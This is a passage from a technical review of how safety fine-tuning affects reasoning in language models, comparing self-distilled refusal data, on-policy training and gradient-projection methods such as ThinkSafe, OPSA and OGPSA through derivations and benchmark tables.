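Let p be the original model's distribution over answers to a harmful prompt, and α the probability that one of its answers passes the filter. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the answers that pass. Lee and colleagues prove that for any training distribution r made up only of acceptable answers,

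$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The first term is the distance the model must move to refuse at all, which no safe dataset can avoid. The second is the extra distance added by refusing in proportions that differ from the model's own. It is zero only when r = p⁺, so the model's own filtered answers are the closest safe target.

Suppose that, when asked a harmful question, a model complies 80% of the time, refuses with an explanation 15% of the time, and refuses with a bare sentence 5% of the time. Its total probability of refusing, α, is 0.2. Training it to always refuse this question therefore requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

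| Distribution | Complies | Refuses with an explanation | Bare refusal | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Its own answers, filtered | 0 | 75% | 25% | 1.61 |
| Its own answers under an instruction to refuse, filtered | 0 | 67% | 33% | 1.63 |
| A dataset of bare refusals | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 |

The dataset of bare refusals diverges from the model's original answers by 1.39 nats more than necessary. In the third row, the instruction changes the model's answers to 10% compliance, 60% explained refusals and 30% bare ones. This slightly shifts the balance between the two kinds of refusal, which adds 0.02 nats of divergence, but 90% of the answers now pass the filter instead of 20%.

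That increase matters because SafeChain's filter keeps a prompt only if all five answers to it are safe. At a pass rate of 20%, it would keep only about three prompts in 10,000. When Lee and colleagues applied this filter to Qwen3-8B without the instruction, the model became no safer. With the instruction, its average rate of harmful answers and needless refusals fell from 19.6% to 4.5%.

The theorem concerns the training targets, though, and implies little about mathematics. Lee and colleagues show that if the filter accepts 99% of the model's answers to harmless prompts, the filtered answers can differ from the unfiltered ones by at most one point on any score from 0 to 100. But the trained model may not match its targets, and SafeChain's prompts are not competition problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence alone does not determine how well the trained model performs.

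### Results on Qwen3

Lee and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA. In each cell below, the first number is average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, over eight answers per question. The second is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better.

| Qwen3 model | Before safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
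|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.0 / 48.2 | 39.9 / 45.3 | 41.7 / 41.9 | 44.0 / 29.7 |
| 1.7B | 64.9 / 35.3 | 60.9 / 37.6 | 65.0 / 25.6 | 64.4 / 17.4 |
| 4B | 74.5 / 22.6 | 73.9 / 31.6 | 74.6 / 20.4 | 77.2 / 5.1 |
| 8B | 76.1 / 19.6 | 78.7 / 29.4 | 78.6 / 15.4 | 78.4 / 4.5 |

ThinkSafe produced the safest model at every size and lowered reasoning accuracy by at most one point. SafeChain is the closest comparison because it starts from the same 40,000 prompts, and ThinkSafe kept about four points more accuracy than SafeChain at the two smaller sizes. At 8 billion parameters, every method appeared to improve reasoning, including DirectRefusal, so the model's score before safety training is probably too low for some reason unrelated to safety. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, ThinkSafe left average accuracy within half a point of its starting value, while SafeChain lowered it by about three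 points and DirectRefusal by less than one. If text as unnatural as DirectRefusal's does so little harm under LoRA, these runs are a weak test of the hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues measured the gap before training, which Xie and colleagues did not. They used perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's examples had a perplexity of 1.55 (a typical probability of 65%) and STAR-1's had a perplexity of 7.35 (14%). Yet training on STAR-1 did not lower this model's reasoning accuracy. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, which again suggests that a large gap does little harm when the dataset is small.

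The most direct test of whether authorship matters had models train on each other's data. Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation each wrote refusals and harmless answers under the same instructions, then trained on the other's. Both lost reasoning accuracy, with Qwen3 losing 22.6 points. An exchange between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter distillation also harmed both. This is good evidence that training on a model's own text does less harm to its reasoning. The quality of the weaker reasoner's data may explain part of the loss, but not all of it, because the better reasoner's data harmed the weaker model too. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on SafeChain, whose answers came from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, it lost only 3.9 points, which is about a sixth of what it lost with the smaller distillation's answers.

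Training a model on text it wrote itself can also degrade its reasoning. After Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own refusals with the thoughts deleted, its reasoning accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 77.2% when they kept the thoughts. A reasoning model rarely answers without thinking, so the edited examples were improbable even though the model had written every word. The hypothesis is therefore better stated in terms of how probable the whole example is, regardless of who wrote it.

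### GRPO and the cost of fresh samples

The model generates ThinkSafe's examples before training starts. The model then changes while the examples stay the same, so they gradually become off-policy. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new answers throughout training. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-0.6B. Their GRPO run rewarded answers that Llama Guard classified as safe and that had a properly formatted thought, and it penalised divergence from the original model.

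The ThinkSafe paper also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the model in training writes an answer and a frozen copy of the original model gives its own probabilities for each next token. Only the copy sees the instruction to refuse. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. Another variant, ThinkSafe with KL, kept the fixed dataset but trained the model to match the original's full set of probabilities on harmless answers.

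| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful answers and over-refusal | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with KL | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The two methods that sampled throughout training kept slightly more reasoning ability, but took seven to twelve times as long as ThinkSafe. The KL variant, which used a fixed dataset, nearly matched their reasoning and produced the safest model. The table covers only one very small model, and the reasoning scores differ by less than two points, so it is better evidence about training time than about which method best preserves reasoning.

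### Why on-policy training forgets less

Broader research on forgetting supports the idea that training on the model's own samples causes less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, which trains on the model's own samples. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining other abilities. With GRPO, the model learned the new task and kept nearly all its accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, even without a penalty for diverging from the original model. With SFT, it forgot more as it learned more.

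To find out why, they built a task small enough to train on to completion. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so many answers were equally correct. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at classifying pictures of clothes. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and reinforcement learning alike. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% on the digit task, even when weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation.

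Two of the experiments go beyond correlation. In the first, the network was trained with plain SFT on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, and it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So SFT is not harmful in itself, and a fixed dataset can cause as little forgetting as live sampling if its contents are close enough to what the model would already produce. The second experiment used the chemistry questions. A simple on-policy method that trains only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method with wrong answers as negative examples did about as badly as SFT. The benefit came from sampling the model's own answers, and learning from mistakes added little.

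Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with essentially the same theorem as Lee and colleagues. Keeping only a model's correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own. Repeating the process as the model changes leads, under certain conditions, to the fully correct model closest to the original.

Applying their result to refusals takes some care, because the divergence that best predicted forgetting was KL(original ‖ trained), the reverse of Lee and colleagues' direction. In the three-answer example, suppose the trained model still complies once in a thousand times. The divergence is then about 5.0 nats if its refusals keep their original proportions and 5.9 if it almost always gives the bare refusal. Most of the divergence in both cases comes from the drop in compliance, which is the purpose of the training. Choosing better words for the refusals can remove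 only a modest part of it, whereas in Lee and colleagues' direction it removes nearly half.

Self-distillation makes on-policy training possible for tasks that have example answers but no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the model a worked example, then train the same model to match the resulting predictions without seeing the example. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one. Seeing the example moved its predictions 0.68 nats from those of the original model, while SFT on the examples moved them 1.26 nats. Unlike SFT, self-distillation also let one model learn three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

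Fixed self-written data may not capture the full benefit. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared live self-distillation with SFT on the same self-teacher's successful answers in a programming experiment. The SFT model learned less of the new task and forgot more of its old abilities. On-policy sampling does not always prevent forgetting, either. *iSDFT* (2026) cites work in which self-distillation increased both forgetting and drift over a series of tasks.

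### How much the author matters under full fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues used only LoRA, which may have protected their models regardless of the training data. Fu, Yu and colleagues (*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026) repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning, using a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and prompts from SafeChain throughout. Their method, OPSA, is on-policy self-distillation with an added instruction. They chose the instruction from 30 candidates by how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. The figures are average accuracies on three mathematics and science tests and two programming tests.

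| Model | Before safety training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Average | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |

Models trained on their own refusals lost on average only one point less in reasoning than models trained on SafeChain's, and two of the five did worse. ThinkSafe did make the models much safer than SafeChain did, with a slightly smaller loss in reasoning. Still, having a model write its own examples is not enough to prevent a safety tax, since Qwen3-0.6B lost more than seven points when fully fine-tuned on its own words.

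Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to training on fixed examples. They found that instructing Qwen3-0.6B to refuse changed its predictions mostly within the first ten tokens of an answer, and much less after the thirtieth. SFT gives every token equal weight, including hundreds unrelated to the decision to refuse. Self-distillation gives little weight to tokens where the model and its teacher already agree.

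This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of live sampling, because OPSA also uses a different instruction from ThinkSafe and learns from full probability distributions. OPSA's average advantage across the five models was 8.7 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH-500, so the two methods were nearly equal in mathematics.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these methods with three runs per benchmark. On Qwen3-1.7B, average reasoning accuracy fell by 5.5 points with STAR-1 and 2.5 with ThinkSafe. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the order reversed, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points with STAR-1 and 1.9 with ThinkSafe. STAR-1's small loss fits the hypothesis, since this model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which also generated the reasoning in STAR-1. ThinkSafe's larger loss does not fit, because ThinkSafe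 trains a model on its own text, which should be the closest match. The difference is small enough to be partly chance.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens suggests why divergence is only a rough guide. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between the model and its instructed teacher, and most of those were function words, changes of phrasing or words on which both already agreed. The researchers therefore trained only on tokens that marked a turn towards refusal or named a risk, about 2% of the total. They also cut off the model's answers where the teacher could no longer reliably correct them. Compared with ordinary self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.7% and the share of attacks resisted rose from 83.5% to 91.2%. A model can learn to refuse without learning the style of its safety data, which accounts for much of the distance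 between that data and the model's own text.

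## Do the gradients of different tasks conflict in language models?

Gradient conflict is the usual explanation for negative transfer, but researchers often infer it from a drop in scores. Scores can also drop because of curvature, refusals or shortened thinking, so testing the explanation requires measuring the gradients. Several groups have done this in language models, mostly for pairs of tasks that don't include safety.

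### Nearly perpendicular gradients

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Average mathematics accuracy fell from 66.5% after the mathematics stage to 59.9% after question answering and 57.7% after creative writing. Code performance fell by about two points after the code stage, and question-answering performance did not fall after its own stage.

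In a separate run, Ding and colleagues trained on all four domains together and periodically computed each domain's gradient. The cosine between the full-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout. They conclude that gradient conflict across the whole model can't fully explain why mathematics performance suffered.

The weakness in this argument is that the gradients were measured during joint training, whereas the large drop occurred during sequential training. The jointly trained model reached 64.8% in mathematics, only two points below a model trained on mathematics alone, so there was little damage to attribute to conflict. The cosine between the gradients could have been different during the question-answering stage of sequential training, when mathematics accuracy fell by more than six points.

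### What a full-model cosine can miss

Cosines near zero are normal between gradients in a large model. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is about 0.00003 for a billion weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares gradients with the direction that would undo a model's alignment training, and reports full-model cosines of about 0.006 even where the two were meaningfully related. With a billion weights, that is about 190 times the typical random value. Real gradients are concentrated in fewer directions than random vectors, so the cosine expected by chance is higher for them. A cosine close to zero is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how large a chance cosine would be.

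A small cosine does limit the first-order damage from a plain gradient step. The rise in the reasoning loss, as a share of the fall in the safety loss, is

$$-\cos(g_R, g_S)\,\frac{\lVert g_R \rVert}{\lVert g_S \rVert}$$

If the safety and reasoning gradients have a cosine of −0.01 and equal length, a small gradient step on the safety loss raises the reasoning loss by only 1% of the amount it lowers the safety loss. If the reasoning gradient is ten times longer, the increase is 10% of that amount.

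Agreement in one layer can also cancel conflict in another. Suppose the inner product of the two gradients is −3 in layer 5 and +3 in layer 15, so that the full-model cosine is zero. A plain gradient step then leaves the reasoning loss unchanged to first order. The conflict in layer 5 matters only if something changes the relative weight of the two layers, as the optimiser can by scaling their updates differently.

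Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. If this doubles the step in layer 5 relative to layer 15, the total becomes −6 + 3 = −3, and the step harms reasoning. Adam's step can also harm reasoning when the cosine is positive. For example, g_R = (1, 2) and g_S = (3, −1) have a cosine of +0.14, but Adam's first step depends only on the signs of g_S, so it follows (1, −1), whose inner product with g_R is −1.

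Adam also averages over past gradients, so its steps lag behind the current gradients. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) simulates this lag as random noise and finds that more noise makes a step less likely to help all tasks at once. Researchers could avoid both problems by comparing the reasoning gradient with the actual change in the weights instead of with the raw safety gradient.

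Finally, no cosine captures the damage that curvature causes.

### Locating the interference

Ding and colleagues then looked at individual attention and MLP modules. The mathematics and question-answering gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others.

Ding and colleagues compared models trained on one domain each to see what training had changed. Between 77% and 89% of the weights had hardly moved. In each layer, they picked out the 10% of MLP neurons that had changed most and measured the overlap between domains as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. They repeated this for the 10% of neurons that were most active while the model worked on each domain. For mathematics and question answering, this overlap was 0.515, so the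 two domains shared about two thirds of their most active neurons. They therefore propose that question-answering training did its damage by changing neurons that the model also uses for mathematics, even though training on the two domains mostly changes different neurons.

In neurons that both domains in a pair had changed heavily, training on code and training on mathematics moved the weights in similar directions at all depths, and training on code had improved performance on mathematics. Training on mathematics and training on question answering moved the weights in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21, so an average over the full model would hide much of the disagreement.

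To test this account, Ding and colleagues undid part of the question-answering update without further training. They scored each neuron on how active it was in both domains, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how strongly the two domains' updates opposed each other. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values before the question-answering stage.

| Share reset | How they chose what to reset | Mathematics accuracy | Share of the drop recovered | Change in question answering |
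|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.3% | At random | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| 1.3% | Activity and size of change | 60.53 | 9.6% | +0.04 |
| 1.3% | Activity and opposition | 60.55 | 9.9% | −0.05 |
| 1.3% | Size of change and opposition | 61.11 | 18.3% | +0.04 |
| 1.3% | All three | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| 9.8% | All three, including attention weights | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

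The largest reset recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and barely affected question answering, so many of the harmful changes apparently weren't needed for the new task. Opposition and size of change each roughly doubled the recovery, but shared activity added only 0.14 points, so it is the least well supported part of the explanation. All the results come from single training runs, and only the 1.3% reset had a random control.

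A short extra stage of mathematics training after the whole sequence worked even better. It raised mathematics accuracy from 57.7% to 66.0% and changed the scores in the other three domains by less than 0.6 points each. This quick recovery suggests that most of the mathematical ability had survived.

Ding and colleagues also found that, before question-answering training began, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the direction of the largest reset as along comparable random directions. This fits the curvature account of forgetting. But by the end of training, the curvature along the same direction had become negative, so a single measurement at the start would poorly predict the total damage.

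Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tried to prevent interference instead of undoing it. For sentiment classification, question answering and translation, they estimated which attention heads and MLPs each task depended on. They then froze the components that two tasks shared and trained the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine cases, performance on the other task was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84% in relative terms.

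However, freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change, so it may reduce forgetting whichever components are frozen. Li and colleagues describe no control with randomly chosen components, and they don't show whether the frozen models learned the first task as well as before. They also report that pairs of tasks that shared more components interfered more, but their figures for Llama-2-7B, the largest model, don't support this. Training it on the SQuAD reading test cut its score on one translation set by 88% with an overlap of 3.5%, while training it on restaurant and business reviews cut its SQuAD score by 0.6% with an overlap of 44.5%. Across that model's 24 task pairs, the correlation between overlap and interference is slightly negative.

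### Positive cosines with clashing signs

Two gradients can point in broadly the same direction and still have opposite signs for many individual weights. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared the gradients from the same examples phrased in different ways. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine similarity between phrasings was 0.54, and the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.29. Yet for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about 20%.

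These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the sign clashes are roughly what you would expect from the cosine alone. If the entries follow a bell curve, two gradients with a cosine of 0.54 have opposite signs in 32% of their entries. With four such gradients, the signs don't all match in nearly 60% of entries. If the four are equally long, their average is also 19% shorter than each of them.

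Sign clashes between paraphrases still had some practical effect. In two small models, following only the majority sign for each weight roughly halved how much answer quality depended on phrasing. The benefit disappeared in two 8-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA. But sign clashes are common even between paraphrases, and perpendicular gradients clash in about half of their entries, so finding many clashes between safety and reasoning would not show that safety training harms reasoning.

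### Unequal gradient sizes

One task can dominate training without conflict if its gradients are much longer than those of other tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 chat models on several tasks, sampling each equally often. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times greater for code than for competition mathematics. In a second mixture of tasks, it was up to 33 times greater for basic arithmetic than for harder mathematics.

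A factor of 33 in squared length is a factor of about 5.7 in length. Suppose task A's gradient is (5.7, 0) and task B's is (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. Their unweighted sum is (5.7, 1), and a small descent step along it lowers A's loss about 33 times as fast as B's.

This can slow B down in absolute terms too, because training programs usually cap the length of the total gradient. With a cap of 1, the sum shrinks to (0.99, 0.17), and B learns at about a sixth of the speed it would alone. PCGrad would not help, since the gradients don't conflict. Adam would help in this example by bringing both entries to a similar size. But when two tasks use the same weights, Adam's size estimates mostly reflect the task with longer gradients, and the other task's contribution stays small.

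Wu and colleagues found that tasks with longer gradients did not always have more to gain, so the imbalance could do harm. They measured how much each task's reward rose around a given step. In the first mixture, code had the longest gradients but some of the smallest gains. In the second, arithmetic gained the least during the later part of training, when the model had already learned most of it. Sampling tasks in proportion to gradient length lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. Differences in reward, advantage and text length did not explain the imbalance between tasks.

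None of the tasks involved safety, and Wu and colleagues did not test SFT. But the same arithmetic would apply to a mixture of refusals and mathematics. Refusals in unfamiliar wording produce long gradients, so they could dominate the update even when half the examples are mathematics problems. A developer who mixes the data equally should also check the gradient lengths.

### Model size

Larger models may have less interference between tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, inserting 100 examples of an artificial comparison task into every hundredth batch. For selected neurons in the first layer, they measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the artificial task. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and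 almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues count a positive cosine as interference, although it would normally mean that ordinary text helps the task. They do so because in the small model the cosine varied widely from batch to batch and seemed to reflect chance overlap. Some of the decline with model size is also expected, since cosines between random vectors shrink as the number of weights grows.

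The models' behaviour is stronger evidence. Larger models retained more of the artificial task between insertions, and they learned rare tasks that smaller ones never did. The proposed explanation is that a large model can fit the common text so well that the gradients from that text become small and leave the features for rarer tasks undisturbed. This explanation depends more on the size of the gradients than on the angle between them.

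Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns more in Llama-3.2-1B than in the larger Llama-2-7B. The average KL divergence between patterns before and after training was roughly 7 to 10 in the smaller model and at most about 1 in the larger one. Model size may not explain this difference, because the larger model was usually trained for fewer passes through the data and belongs to an older generation.

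It's unclear how far this carries over to safety fine-tuning, where the data usually contains no reasoning. Fu and colleagues' SafeChain runs fit the pattern, because the smallest Qwen3 model lost the most reasoning accuracy and the largest lost none. But DirectRefusal damaged s1.1-32B, so size alone is not enough protection.

### Safety and reasoning gradients

Direct measurements of the conflict between safety and reasoning gradients are scarce. Sun and colleagues base the projection step in SAVeR² on this conflict. Their method must compute the inner product of the two gradients at every step, but the main text includes none of the values. Publishing them for several safety datasets, along with the accuracy lost from training on each, would directly test the theory.

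Zhu and colleagues compared safety with reasoning in the model's activations rather than its gradients. They derived one direction from the difference between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompts and another from four reasoning benchmarks, then computed the cosine between the two in every layer. This can show whether a model represents refusal and reasoning in related ways, but not whether a training step for one would harm the other.

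Other measurements compare the safety gradient with the gradient of whatever task a customer wants to teach a model. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.02 when the customer's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Since training a model to do exactly what its safety training forbids gives a cosine of only −0.16, a strongly negative cosine between refusals and mathematics is unlikely. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between the gradients of the two objectives in "a large fraction" of steps. That is weak evidence of conflict, since unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product about half the time.

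In the closest test, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models. For every attention head, they computed the cosine between the gradient on 500 harmful prompts and the gradient on 500 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They also switched off each head in turn to measure how much it mattered for MMLU and for refusals. They gave a head a high conflict score if its two gradients opposed each other and it mattered more for MMLU than for refusals.

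They then ran safety training with LoRA on either all the heads or only a quarter of them. The training data were half harmful and half harmless prompts. The table gives averages over three runs, and the safety column shows the average share of attacks resisted on three tests.

| Model and heads trained | GSM8K | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 87.4 | 44.4 | 67.2 |
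| All heads | 20.8 | 19.2 | 90.6 |
| Random quarter | 75.7 | 39.7 | 94.4 |
| Quarter with the highest conflict scores | 68.8 | 42.9 | 91.8 |
| Quarter with the lowest conflict scores | 77.2 | 43.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 91.0 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| All heads | 24.2 | 26.8 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 71.4 | 61.7 | 78.6 |
| Quarter with the highest conflict scores | 36.2 | 40.2 | 77.3 |
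| Quarter with the lowest conflict scores | 83.8 | 60.0 | 81.5 |

Training the low-conflict heads instead of the high-conflict ones left Qwen's GSM8K score 48 points higher and made the model slightly safer. The GSM8K difference was only 8 points in Llama and zero in Mistral, a weaker model at mathematics. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads also worked nearly as well as training the low-conflict quarter, so training fewer heads accounted for much of the benefit there.

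The results don't show that opposing gradients caused the losses. Cai and colleagues report that the conflict score predicted the damage, with correlations of at least 0.73, but each correlation comes from just four groups of heads. They found that the cosine alone, without the measure of each head's importance, did not predict the damage reliably.

Much of the damage also seems to have been a change in how the models answered. In one published example, which asks for the total number of frogs in two lakes, the model trained on all heads wrote only "66", with no working, while the low-conflict version worked through the steps and correctly answered 81. The MMLU gradient is poorly suited to detecting this kind of damage because an MMLU answer is a single letter, with no written reasoning. A gradient computed on worked solutions might pick out different heads, and Cai and colleagues found that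 the pattern of conflict changed with the task they used to measure it.

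## Removing the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning

Cai and colleagues limited the damage from safety training by choosing which attention heads to train. Gradient projection instead keeps every weight trainable and changes the direction of each step, as in the earlier two-weight example. Two 2026 methods apply it to safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment) in February, in the study discussed above that retested data mixing, weight averaging and LoRA. Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced SAVeR² in November, combining projection with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

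### OGPSA step by step

OGPSA needs a few reference examples of the abilities it should protect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 200 examples from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, for truthfulness. Training then works as follows:

1. Every K steps, compute the gradient of the loss on each reference set at the current weights. K is 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO.
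2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1. Scale the first to length 1, subtract from the second its component along the first, and scale what remains. If almost nothing remains, drop it.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient and subtract its component along each of these vectors u_j:

$$\tilde g_S = g_S - \sum_j (g_S \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

4. Move the weights against the projected gradient.

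This step leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that no other direction with that property lowers the safety loss faster.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because it rules out improvements as well as harm. Suppose a model has three weights, the reference gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−1, 2, 2). The safety gradient conflicts with the first reference gradient and agrees with the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order changes are:

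| Update | Safety loss | First reference loss | Second reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety gradient | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Remove only the conflict | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| OGPSA | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

OGPSA gives up half of the available safety gain to stop the second reference loss from improving. In a real model the waste is probably much smaller, because gradients are usually close to perpendicular. But if the safety gradient had a cosine of 0.05 with each of two perpendicular reference directions, projection would remove only 0.5% of its squared length, which seems too little to matter. Sun, Zhang and colleagues publish no cosines, and they list diagnostics of gradient conflict as future work.

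### What OGPSA recovered

The table shows the results of SFT on 10,000 refusals for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The stereotypes row gives the share of questions about stereotypes that the model refuses, and HHH tests whether the model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. The last two columns give the change from the starting score as a percentage of that score.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT | OGPSA | Relative change, SFT | Relative change, OGPSA |
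|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 | +301% | +260% |
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | +102% | +95% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 65.5 | 87.0 | 87.5 | +33% | +34% |
| Stereotypes | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | +3% | +3% |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | −76% | +8% |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 0% | +1% |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | −2% | 0% |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | −11% | −2% |
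| HHH | 88.8 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 0% | +1% |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 | −10% | −10% |
| Mean | | | | +33.9% | +39.1% |

OGPSA recovered most of the loss on IFEval and all of it on SimpleQA, but almost none on AdvGLUE. It also lowered the model's score by 3 points on StrongREJECT and nearly 7 on WildChat. That is a much better trade-off than weight averaging, which recovered slightly less on IFEval and lowered the StrongREJECT score by 24 points. OGPSA did not make the model easier to attack with automatically optimised prompts. One such attack succeeded 32% of the time after plain SFT and 26% after OGPSA.

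OGPSA had its best result when DPO followed SFT, raising IFEval from 51.9% to 64.0%, almost the starting score. StrongREJECT also rose slightly, from 95.5 to 97.1, but MMLU fell by 1.5 points. Although the results have no error bars, the IFEval gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because OGPSA also improved IFEval under SFT in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

OGPSA lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes.

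### A summary score that depends on SimpleQA

OGPSA scores 39.1 on the summary measure described earlier, the mean of the relative changes, and plain SFT scores 33.9. Sun, Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on this figure alone. Because the changes are relative, a gain of the same number of points counts for more when the starting score is low. SimpleQA began at only 3.33%, so OGPSA's advantage of 2.8 percentage points there adds 8.5 to its summary score, while its disadvantage of 6.6 points on WildChat subtracts only 4.1.

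OGPSA leads only because of SimpleQA. Without it, plain SFT scores 46.2 and OGPSA 42.5. For Llama, the two methods tie at 29.3 when SimpleQA is excluded. For Qwen after SFT and DPO, OGPSA still leads without SimpleQA, but by 48.5 to 47.1 instead of 42.7 to 34.0. The ordinary average of the ten Qwen scores after SFT is 66.4 for plain SFT and 66.7 for OGPSA.

The comparison with GPM, an older projection method from research on continual learning, also depends on SimpleQA. GPM reached 61.9% on IFEval and 86.7 on StrongREJECT, close to OGPSA on both, but only 1.06% on SimpleQA. Excluding SimpleQA raises GPM's summary score from 32.6 to 43.8, slightly above OGPSA's.

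The gain on IFEval is still real, and a developer who cares about instruction following would probably accept a 3-point drop on StrongREJECT for it. But the summary score combines four safety measures with six ability measures, so a method that is less safe but slightly better at trivia can score highest.

### Which reference examples matter

The ablations for Qwen after SFT give some idea of what the projection protects.

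| Reference examples | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 0.79 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| Helpfulness | 1.16 | 58.0 | 91.6 |
| Truthfulness | 3.70 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| Both | 3.61 | 63.0 | 87.4 |
| Both, gradients never refreshed | 1.02 | 58.0 | 89.0 |
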